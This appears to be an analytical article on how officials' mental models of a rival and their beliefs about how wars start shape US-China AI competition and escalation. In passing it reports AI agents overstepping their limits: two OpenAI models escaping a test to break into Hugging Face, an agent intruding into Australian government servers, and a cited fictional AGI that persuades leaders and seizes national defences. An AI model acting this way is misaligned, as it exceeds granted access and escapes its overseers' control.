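# How policymakers' mental models of an AI rival shape escalation in AI competition

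## What officials believe about a rival's AI, and what counts as escalation

Officials who make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely see inside a rival state's AI programme. They act on a mental model of it, a simplified account of what it is for, how advanced it is, who controls it, and how a dispute over it might lead to war. The main example is competition between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest AI systems. Since the early Cold War, scholars have studied how leaders view their adversaries, but few have measured how the officials in charge of AI view theirs, so claims on the subject rely heavily on inference.

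On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released a model called Kimi K3, which beat the top models of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's coding tests. Moonshot also planned to make K3 open-weight, so that anybody could download and run it. Until then American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). As recently as April CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best. American officials now had to decide whether to press for faster American development, restrict what Chinese companies can buy, open talks with Beijing, or wait for better tests.

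Officials cannot tell from test scores alone which of these policies is sensible. Restriction looks right if K3 is largely a copy of American work, but it may already have failed if Chinese engineers developed K3 independently. If Beijing never meant to race, an American sprint could start a race that neither side needed.

Within a week, Washington chose restriction, at least in words. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model (training its own model on the other's answers) and of using restricted chips. Hamit's *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions. Kratsios published no evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026), and some industry experts doubted that the Anthropic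 model had been out long enough to explain K3. Later tests were less alarming than the first headlines. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 lagged well behind American models at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its figure for K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wide margin of error. By September K3 had slipped from third to ninth in one widely used ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Nobody could have known in July that the picture would look less alarming two months later.

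### The basic terms

A mental model is a simplified account of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict it. For example, even intelligent people sometimes think of a thermostat as a kind of tap and turn it to the maximum to warm the room faster, but this doesn't work.

A policymaker's mental model of a rival state is a set of linked beliefs about its aims, capability and internal unity. Political psychologists call it a bad-faith model when it treats the rival's friendly acts as deception or weakness. Mental models of China's AI programme vary considerably. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes two extremes. In one, Beijing is racing to the frontier and funding enormous training runs. In the other, it puts adoption first and builds the occasional large model to signal progress, so the same model release could fit either view.

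A picture of war is a broader belief about why wars start in general. People trace wars to bad actors (the folk picture), to calculated interest (realpolitik), or to interactions that nobody intended (the systems-theoretic picture). Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* suggests that American foreign-policy elites worry too little about AI because of "rational actorism", a naive faith that people behave rationally. This is a commentator's theory, offered without a survey of those elites.

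Framing is public wording that presents an issue through one image. For example, a shop can describe the same prices as a discount for cash or a surcharge on cards. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", he frames AI as a contest with one winner. Officials may choose a framing because it persuades an audience, so their speeches are weak evidence of what they believe.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind, even if neither intends harm. AI makes the dilemma worse because each side has to guess what the other has. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. One result is racing, in which a state speeds up AI development, sacrificing some safety, because it expects its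 rival to do the same.

Most talk of an AI race treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the prize. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some writers expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, and so to a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for one state to dominate the others lastingly. Others doubt this. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and could sometimes fail.

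### Who leads, who builds, and what each side restricts

Epoch AI, a research group, has a capability index that shows every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The newest figures show a wider gap than the July headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The article puts the lag at up to nine months. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's method accounts for a little of the gap.

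Other measures show the two countries nearly tied. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between their best models at 2.7%. After DeepSeek, another Chinese company, launched V4.1 Flash in September, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found that it scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap was 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

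These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage gap on a test and a lag in months measure different things. When all the best models score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can represent many months of work. An official can therefore accurately quote either "three per cent" or "nine months" to support an image of the rival they already hold.

The American lead in hardware is larger and less ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that the United States took about 72% of the world's newly supplied AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%, as reported in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. China's advantage is electricity, with nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity added since 2020 against roughly 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *Why the US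 May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that abundant power cannot make up for missing advanced chips. Qian examines several such supposed Chinese advantages and finds most of them irrelevant to frontier AI.

Companies build the leading AI systems in both countries. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the main Chinese ones are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, unlike the strongest American ones.

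The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it moved to close a gap in those controls that let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies train frontier models on far larger clusters. The United States also restricts imports of Chinese humanoid robots. China's main lever is minerals, and its limits on magnet exports have already affected Tesla's robot project, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the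 US and China clash over AI* (2026) reported. The two governments also agreed, at a summit in Washington in late September, to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

### The ladder of escalation

Escalation is any step that makes AI competition faster, more hostile or more violent. A ladder is a convenient way to arrange these steps, from the mildest to the worst.

| Step | Nearest instance between the United States and China | Standing in late 2026 |
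|---|---|---|
| Relaxed safety rules | The Trump administration vows to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning (Rendall and colleagues) | Observed as declared policy |
| More state funding | A congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 (Rendall and colleagues) | A crash programme is a proposal; the largest sums on record are private |
| Export controls | American limits on chips, Chinese limits on magnets (The Straits Times) | Observed on both sides |
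| Faster military adoption | At least seven university labs that support China's armed forces have sought Nvidia chips (The Straits Times) | Observed in part; the pace is secret |
| Covert sabotage | A proposed exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS) | Discussed only |
| Open attack | Warnings that a race could trigger a war (Rendall and colleagues) | Discussed only |

The label "discussed only" is less reliable for sabotage, in the fifth row, than for air strikes on data centres, in the sixth. An air strike would be obvious, but sabotage is designed so that nobody can prove it, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Distillation also fits the ladder poorly. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in "malicious" campaigns, a charge that Beijing calls unfounded.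 If the charge is true, the campaigns were covert and hostile, but they copied American systems without damaging them. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

States can also skip rungs, although the ladder metaphor suggests that they climb one at a time. Some security specialists worry that a rogue AI agent could set off a cyberattack that the target government mistakes for a deliberate one. War elsewhere can push states up the middle rungs. Drawing on case studies and existing literature, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition between great powers by showing what works on the battlefield. They do not estimate the size of this effect. At the top of the ladder, fear of a rival's AGI would mostly supply a motive for a preventive attack,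 which aims to stop a future shift in power, rather than a pre-emptive attack, which answers a strike that the attacker believes to be imminent.

### Why scholars dispute the term "arms race"

Whether AI competition amounts to an "arms race" is disputed. The term seems fair for weapons but misleading for the whole industry. Unlike a missile, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity, and most of its growth would continue without military demand. Critics add that armed forces account for a small share of the spending (American private investment alone came to $285.9 billion in the Stanford index) and that the developers are private companies with commercial customers. Commercial AI may also be of limited use in combat. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI does well in business because of plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, whereas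 war involves uncertainty, rare events and anarchy. On that view, a lead in chatbots is a poor guide to a lead in fighting power. Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless see arms-race dynamics already at work in military AI. Rendall and colleagues apply the phrase to the pursuit of superintelligence, but add that the winner may lose as well, because humans could lose control of what they have built.

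### From image to reaction

If mental models drive escalation, they do so in three steps. An official's image of the rival shapes how the official judges an event, that judgement leads to a policy, and the rival reacts to the policy. Each step needs separate evidence.

To show that officials' image of a rival shapes their judgement, a researcher would want interviews, surveys or private papers that reveal what they believed before the event. Qian's evidence is more limited. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing AI down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how big. Qian concludes that perceived threat, more than any benchmark, decides how large a lead feels safe. The argument is plausible, but it rests on conversations during one trip and does not compare people who hold different images of China.

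The link from judgement to policy is also complicated, because a government contains many officials whose judgements can differ. The Commerce Department announced its November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agencies were split (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A policy also doesn't reveal what its supporters believe about the rival, because opposite beliefs can lead to the same policy. A person who thinks Chinese companies can only copy will favour chip controls, and so may a person who thinks they are brilliant and lack only chips.

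Most of the visible Chinese reaction so far comes from companies. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese firm Huawei. This looks like a response to American controls, but it does not show how Chinese officials interpret the intent behind those controls. Their interpretation depends on the image of America they already hold.

The events of 2026 also fit three explanations that compete with mental models at every link. First, the threat may be real. K3 came close to the American frontier, and officials with quite different images of China might have reacted the same way. Second, domestic politics may matter more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described predictions of "intense congressional oversight" when the chip rule arrived, and the rule was likely to help the Commerce Department answer its critics, according to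 The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. Third, companies lobby for policies that serve their commercial interests. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* noted that K3 had set off a selloff in American technology shares. Anthropic, which had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, competes with it for customers. The head of Nvidia, which sells chips, defended American firms' use of Chinese models.

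Officials' images of a rival may still matter, because someone has to judge even a real threat, and politicians and companies need a picture of China that their audience will accept. Showing that these images matter requires cases in which officials with the same facts, party and commercial ties still disagree about what the rival is doing.

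## Three pictures of war: folk, realpolitik and systems-theoretic

Three officials can read the same report on a Chinese AI model, accept every figure in it and still want different policies, because they hold different beliefs about how wars begin. One may want to know whether Beijing is an aggressor, another what each government expects to gain by fighting, and the third how the two countries' armed forces and computers might react to each other in ways that start a war.

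The folk, realpolitik and systems-theoretic pictures of war are ideal types, simplified extremes that help to sort beliefs, and most people probably mix them. No published study seems to have classified officials by these pictures or tested whether the pictures they hold predict what they do.

The closest precedent for these three pictures is a scheme that the mathematician Anatol Rapoport set out in his introduction to the 1968 Penguin edition of *On War*, by the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Rapoport distinguished three philosophies of war. In the political philosophy, which Clausewitz held, war is a tool that states use for their own ends, and it resembles a strategy game such as chess. In the eschatological philosophy, history is heading for a final struggle that some nation, class or faith has a mission to win. In the cataclysmic philosophy, war is a disaster, like a fire or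 an epidemic. The scheme was not neutral, because Rapoport thought that American strategists who treated nuclear war as a kind of chess were dangerous.

### Folk: wars have culprits

In the folk picture, the actors are leaders and nations, each with a character. War starts when an aggressor decides that its victims are weak or irresolute, so strength and resolve keep the peace. People who think this way often cite Munich in 1938, where Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia but were still at war with him a year later.

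On this view, the same AI chips and code are a defence in friendly hands and a threat in Beijing's. The natural response is to stay ahead, deny the rival whatever it needs, and avoid concessions that might look weak.

The best defence of the folk picture is that aggressors exist. Hitler wanted a war, and a hotline between Berlin and Warsaw would not have prevented it. Leaders' convictions also explain much that a colder analysis leaves out. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a military historian's blog, argues that ideology explains the Trump administration's foreign policy better than realism, domestic politics or party infighting. When officials cannot see what a rival's computers can do, the rival's past conduct may be the best evidence they have.

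The main weakness of the folk picture is that people who hold it tend to explain a rival's threatening acts by its character and their own by circumstances. If officials in both capitals do this, each side will mistake the other's precautions for aggression. The picture also does not allow for a hostile act that nobody chose.

Despite its name, the folk picture is not held by all ordinary people. In *Folk Realism* (2012), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw studied how strongly different citizens hold the assumptions of realism, the academic theory closest to realpolitik. Voters and ministers alike can think in terms of villains or of national interest.

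### Realpolitik: wars are failed bargains

Realists treat states as the main actors. In ACOUP's summary of the theory, states pursue power and security, mostly rationally, and neither morality nor law restrains them much. On this view, war is either a deliberate choice or a failed bargain, and a rival's character hardly matters because any state in its position would do much the same.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the bargaining version its standard form. Fearon asks why states fight, since war destroys things that both sides value and there should therefore always be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1, that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would destroy things worth *a* to A and *b* to B. War is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A should accept any deal that gives it more than that.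 War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B should accept any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Any deal that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than war. If *p* is 0.6 and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, that range is 0.5 to 0.7.

Wars between rational states therefore need an explanation, and Fearon offers three. One is private information. If B wrongly thinks that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, B will concede at most 0.4, but A demands at least 0.5, so no deal is possible. In general, the bargain fails when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined costs of the war. A could try to correct B by revealing its strength, but weak states also claim to be strong, and revealing a secret weapon may make it useless.

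Fearon's next explanation is a commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more later, which is why preventive wars happen. Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, but gives them less weight because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

AI fits the first of these explanations well. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can hardly tell which algorithms run inside it. The problem will grow if companies keep their best models for internal use. Delaney adds that a few spies in the rival's leading project would help a great deal. Chinese espionage in American laboratories, which American officials treat as a hostile act, might therefore make war a little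 less likely by giving Beijing a more accurate idea of American strength.

A realist sees a rival's AI programme as a change in the balance of power that is unusually hard to measure. They respond by measuring it as well as possible, matching it, deterring its use and agreeing to mutual limits where both sides gain. A realist can therefore favour chip controls one year and an arms-control deal the next without changing their mind about China.

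Realists can go wrong by assuming too much calculation. Mann, in *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, notes that unexpected terrain or enemy dispositions decided six of the seven biggest battles of the Hundred Years' War, so leaders were poor judges of *p*. Mann also describes how the Roman Senate debated wars at length, considering the expected profit and often domestic rivalries, but ignored the lives that would be lost. ACOUP doubts that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has maximised Russian power, although realists had explained it as an attempt to do so. Officials can also apply the model unevenly. According to Nonzero, Americans see the domestic pressures on their own president but may imagine that Xi Jinping is free to pursue China's interests coolly, when he may sometimes have to indulge nationalist feeling.

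Speeches can also mislead anyone trying to identify an official's picture of war. Realism is a theory of how states behave, and if it were fully true, nobody would need to urge a government to follow it. ACOUP suggests that many self-described realists may use the theory to justify convictions they already had, and proposes asking what they have had to give up because of it. An official whose analysis of China never leads to a recommendation they dislike may not be doing realist analysis.

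### Allison's three models of one crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, is the classic example of an event with several explanations. Graham Allison gave three, first in a 1969 article and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

Allison's rational actor model treats each government as a single mind. In its account of the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow sent the missiles to improve a poor strategic position, and Washington chose a naval blockade because it was firmer than a protest and safer than an air strike.

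The organisational process model treats a government as a collection of large organisations that follow routines. It explains actions that would look stupid if one person had chosen them. In the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet crews built the missile sites to their standard layout and at first without camouflage, so American analysts recognised them from the air. American air force planners classed the missiles as mobile and advised that a strike could not be sure of destroying them all, which made a blockade more attractive.

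In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and see different stakes. The blockade emerged from a group of advisers who at first disagreed widely.

An analyst could ask the same three sets of questions about Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. What did Beijing gain from it? Was the company following its usual release schedule? Which ministries and firms wanted an open-weight model, and which did not? Most public argument about K3 has focused on the first question, which assumes that Beijing decided on the release.

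### Systems-theoretic: wars that nobody ordered

In the systems-theoretic picture, organisations, procedures, sensors and software act alongside leaders, and war can start because they are all connected. Robert Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) defines a system as a set of parts in which a change in one produces changes in others, and the whole behaves in ways that nobody could predict by studying the parts separately. Two governments may each act sensibly on their own terms and still produce a result that neither wanted.

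Accident theory explains how this happens inside organisations. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some technologies have two dangerous properties. They are interactively complex, so small failures combine in ways that operators neither foresee nor understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called an occasional serious accident in such a system "normal" because the risk is built in, not because accidents are frequent.

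Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long list of near misses. During the missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it rang the klaxon that signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his car's lights to stop them. Sagan argued that the alarm, a safety device, had created a new way for things to go wrong.

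More computing can make a system of this kind less stable even when the computers make no mistakes. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) cites researcher John Mallery's warning about programs that advise on nuclear war. Mallery described the danger in terms of "gain", the engineering term for how strongly a system amplifies its inputs. Higher gain makes a small disturbance more likely to grow into a large one.

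Ordinary gaps between databases can be just as lethal. In late February 2026, an American strike on the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. The people who needed the warning never saw it.

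On the systems-theoretic view, a rival's AI programme adds new parts to a system the two countries already share. How the rival tests its agents, and how fast its armed forces react to an alarm, can matter as much as its intentions. Policymakers who hold this view would respond by slowing things down and building in checks. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists such proposals, including a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and human control over consequential cyberattacks.

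Systems thinking does not always lead to restraint, however. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Timothy Clancy on an AI Cold War*, Timothy Clancy, who studies violence as a complex system at the University of Maryland, describes the AI race as two connected feedback loops. Each loop is harmless alone, since a country that falls behind just works to catch up, but together they drive both countries faster and faster even though each is only trying to keep its place. Clancy concludes that neither country can risk dropping out, and a believer in the folk picture would give the same advice.

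The systems-theoretic picture tends to underrate motive. A government that looks for system failures may miss an enemy. If it accepts every claim that a machine acted alone, it also encourages rivals to attack and use that excuse. Almost every war involves some confusion, so a determined analyst can find a systems explanation for almost any war.

### Where the older categories do not fit

None of these authors was trying to define the trio, and their categories only partly line up with it.

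| Category | Nearest picture | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rapoport: political | Realpolitik | Close match |
| Rapoport: eschatological | Folk | Strength can win the final struggle but cannot prevent it |
| Rapoport: cataclysmic | Folk or systems-theoretic | Rapoport allows two versions: a disaster that others threaten to inflict on "us", and one that befalls humanity with nobody to blame |
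| Kertzer and McGraw: folk realism | Realpolitik | Despite the name, it is not a belief in bad actors |
| Fearon: bargaining failure | Realpolitik | Both sides may regret the war, as in the systems-theoretic picture, but they choose it |
| Allison: rational actor | Realpolitik or folk | The single mind can be prudent or wicked |
| Allison: organisational process | Systems-theoretic | It covers routines within one government more than links between two |
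| Allison: governmental politics | None | Officials act on purpose, yet the result may be nobody's aim |
| Perrow and Sagan: normal accidents | Systems-theoretic | Perrow's power plants have no enemy; Sagan's bombers do |
| Jervis: system effects | Systems-theoretic or realpolitik | Many of Jervis's systems consist of states calculating about each other |

The most serious omission from these three pictures is the eschatological philosophy, because it is common in writing about AGI. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), Zweibelson (2026) argues that conventional strategy cannot contain AGI and calls for a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war, intended to let the "Free World" win the AGI race and survive the dangers that would remain for the winner.

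The article opens with a fictional war that combines all three pictures. An American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop a Chinese AGI from destroying the Free World, and takes control of national defences on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds, and the two systems destroy each other along with most modern technology. The story has a villainous bloc, as in the folk picture, and a spiral of escalation between machines. It also includes the end of civilisation, which has no place in any of the three pictures. An official who believes that AGI will permanently settle the course of history may draw conclusions that none of them would predict.

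### An AI agent in Australian government servers

In September 2026, on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers (The Straits Times, *US v China*, 2026). No government had ordered the intrusion. Because Australia is an American ally and OpenAI is an American company, hardly anyone had reason to see it as an attack by the United States. How would Canberra or Washington have interpreted the same act by a Chinese company's agent?

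A believer in the folk picture would see China breaking into an allied government. They would give little weight to the difference between a company and a state, and the claim that nobody ordered the intrusion would sound to them like a cover story. They would want to name and punish the culprit to deter another attempt. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nonzero quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman on the episode: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

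A realist would ask what Beijing stood to gain. If the servers held nothing of value, an accident would be more plausible, because a state would hardly risk a quarrel for so little. But a state caught spying has a strong reason to call it an accident, so the realist would want evidence that is hard to fake, such as access to the agent's logs. Even a real accident would show what Chinese agents can do. The realist would respond in a measured way, perhaps as part of a wider bargain.

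A policymaker with a systems-theoretic picture would start with the agent's task, its permissions and the barrier that failed. The two OpenAI models at Hugging Face were still trying to solve the test they had been set, and nobody had told them not to look outside. The policymaker would urgently need to know whether other agents were still running, and would respond by contacting the developer, stopping those agents and agreeing on how to report the next case. If the intrusion were an intelligence operation, this response would work to the advantage of the people who had ordered it.

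These pictures of war matter most before officials know the facts. When Hugging Face discovered its break-in, it did not know who was responsible, and it found out only when OpenAI came forward days later. A Chinese company might be slower to admit to an intrusion at a foreign ministry, and Western officials might be slower to believe it. In the meantime, they would have to rely on what they already thought about China and war.

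Private machines can cause friction between governments without any hacking. In mid-June 2026, a small drone boat made by the American start-up Seasats got close enough to photograph a Chinese warship 105 kilometres off the Philippines. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* describes the company as baiting warships to impress investors. Both governments issued official responses, and the encounter became another report of Chinese aggression.

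### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the most detailed account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

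Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. The later accounts rely on CNN's reporting, which drew on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

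Some retellings have also changed the facts. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, an analysis in the American magazine *The National Interest* dates the episode to 26 September and claims that the AI-assisted report misidentified the ship. The date cannot be right, because CNN had published its story eight days earlier. CNN's sources also described an error about the cargo, not the ship. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) repeated the September date in its headline.

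If CNN's sources are right, the episode fits the systems-theoretic picture closely. Nobody in Washington had decided to confront China. The second use of AI did as much damage as the first, because it presented a guess in the format commanders associate with checked intelligence. Loose coupling, in Perrow's terms, saved the situation, because a cargo ship is slow and there was time for someone to look again.

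The folk picture helps explain why the report was believable. Officials who already suspected China of arming America's enemies would have found a report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship alarming but plausible. This is an inference, since nobody has published what the commanders believed. A realist would add that Washington had an interest in stopping such a cargo, and that the boarding would have been a deliberate act of policy based on a false premise.

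The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly partly because officials fear falling behind China. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a plan to give three million military and civilian staff advanced AI tools. Some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and the Indian Express cites a source who claims that similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If so, the fear of falling behind China in AI is making mistakes about China more likely.

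### Do accidents cause wars?

Realists reasonably reply that accidents rarely cause wars between states that have nothing to fight about. In *The Causes of War* (1973), Geoffrey Blainey went further and denied that any war is accidental. He argued that governments may misjudge how long or bloody a war will be, but they decide to fight it.

A lot of historical evidence supports this view. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency, and China rejected the explanation. As in the nightmare scenarios about AI, the victim took a targeting error to be deliberate, yet the bombing led to protests and compensation rather than war. Even 1914, the usual example of a war that nobody wanted, is less clear than it looks. The historian Christopher Clark called the leaders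 of that year sleepwalkers, but in a passage quoted in GESDA's *AI Futures* he describes them as "constantly scheming and calculating", with a narrow view of what might follow.

A similar disagreement came up after the Hugging Face break-in. Nonzero imagined a scenario in which a non-state group uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, hawks blame China, the president retaliates in kind, and the conflict escalates to missile strikes. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that Washington was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has generally stayed limited anyway. Nonzero answered that this assumes capable intelligence staff and a president who listens to them.

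No accidental nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, but this record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 77 years without an event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 3 in 77, or about 3.9% a year. This figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and it assumes that every year was equally dangerous. At that upper bound, the chance of at least one such war in 25 years would be 63%.

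Realists and systems thinkers can accept each other's main point. The United States and China have conflicts of interest, above all over Taiwan, so the realist's condition for a dangerous accident already holds. The Duluth alarm, set off by a bear during the Cuban missile crisis, was frightening because the two superpowers were already close to war. A realist would try to settle or contain the underlying dispute, while a systems thinker would try to improve the alarms, and a government could do both. The choice is harder when the measures conflict. For example, keeping forces on high alert may deter a calculating rival, but it also leaves less time to find out that an alarm is false.

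## How American officials picture China's AI programme

An official with general beliefs about how wars start still has to decide what kind of rival China is. In November 2026 the Trump administration was divided over how hard to press China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months pushing for tighter controls on Chinese access to American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Trump, who was courting Xi Jinping, and a group of advisers sceptical of commercial warfare had slowed the process. The new rule appeared hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia, where Bessent was due to discuss AI safety with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Trump and Bessent may have had different images of China, or they may have agreed about China and differed over how much a quarrel would cost the American economy.

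Political psychologists have a theory of how officials form such images, known as image theory, and have tested parts of it in experiments.

### From three judgements to an image

In *National Images and International Systems* (1959), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that people act on the world as it appears to them. He took an example from the mathematician Lewis Richardson, whose models of arms races made each country's reaction depend on the other's hostility. Boulding pointed out that each country reacts to its image of that hostility. Experience may correct a false image in the long run, but officials usually have to act sooner.

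The political scientist Richard Cottam later sorted images of other countries into a few recurring types. In *Images in International Relations*, Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) traced these types to three judgements an observer makes about another country: whether its goals are a threat or an opportunity, how its power compares with that of the observer's country, and whether its culture is equal or inferior. Each combination produces a stereotype and accompanying feelings. The table gives the paper's four types and the expectations that image theorists usually associate with them.

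| Image | Goals | Power | Culture | What the observer then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Threat | Similar | Similar | Aggressive aims and a disciplined leadership that exploits any weakness |
| Ally | Shared benefit | Similar | Similar | Good intentions, and honest mistakes when things go wrong |
| Colony | Opportunity | Weaker | Inferior | A people who need guidance, and a few troublemakers |
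| Degenerate | Opportunity | Similar or stronger | In decline | A rich but divided country that will back down |

The last column is the one that affects policy, because the observer fills it in without evidence. If a leading Chinese laboratory stops talking about its next model, an American official with an enemy image of China may suspect a breakthrough kept secret on orders from Beijing. If a French laboratory did the same, the official would probably assume that its model was delayed.

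Judgements about culture still appear in the argument over whether Chinese engineers can invent or only copy. An official who thinks they can only copy will take a strong Chinese model as evidence of theft. That official's image of China doesn't quite match any of the four images in image theory, because the enemy in that theory is an equal.

### The 1997 experiments

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people who accept one part of each image tend to accept the rest. They also tested whether the image changes how people interpret new information, and whether people's policy choices follow from what they believe and feel about the other country. The participants included "inexperienced analysts", so the results do not measure policymakers.

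For three of the four images, people held the parts as a package. With the enemy image, feelings and beliefs together predicted which policies people chose. If that holds for officials, a briefing that corrects their beliefs about Chinese AI may change their policy less than its author hopes, because it doesn't address their feelings.

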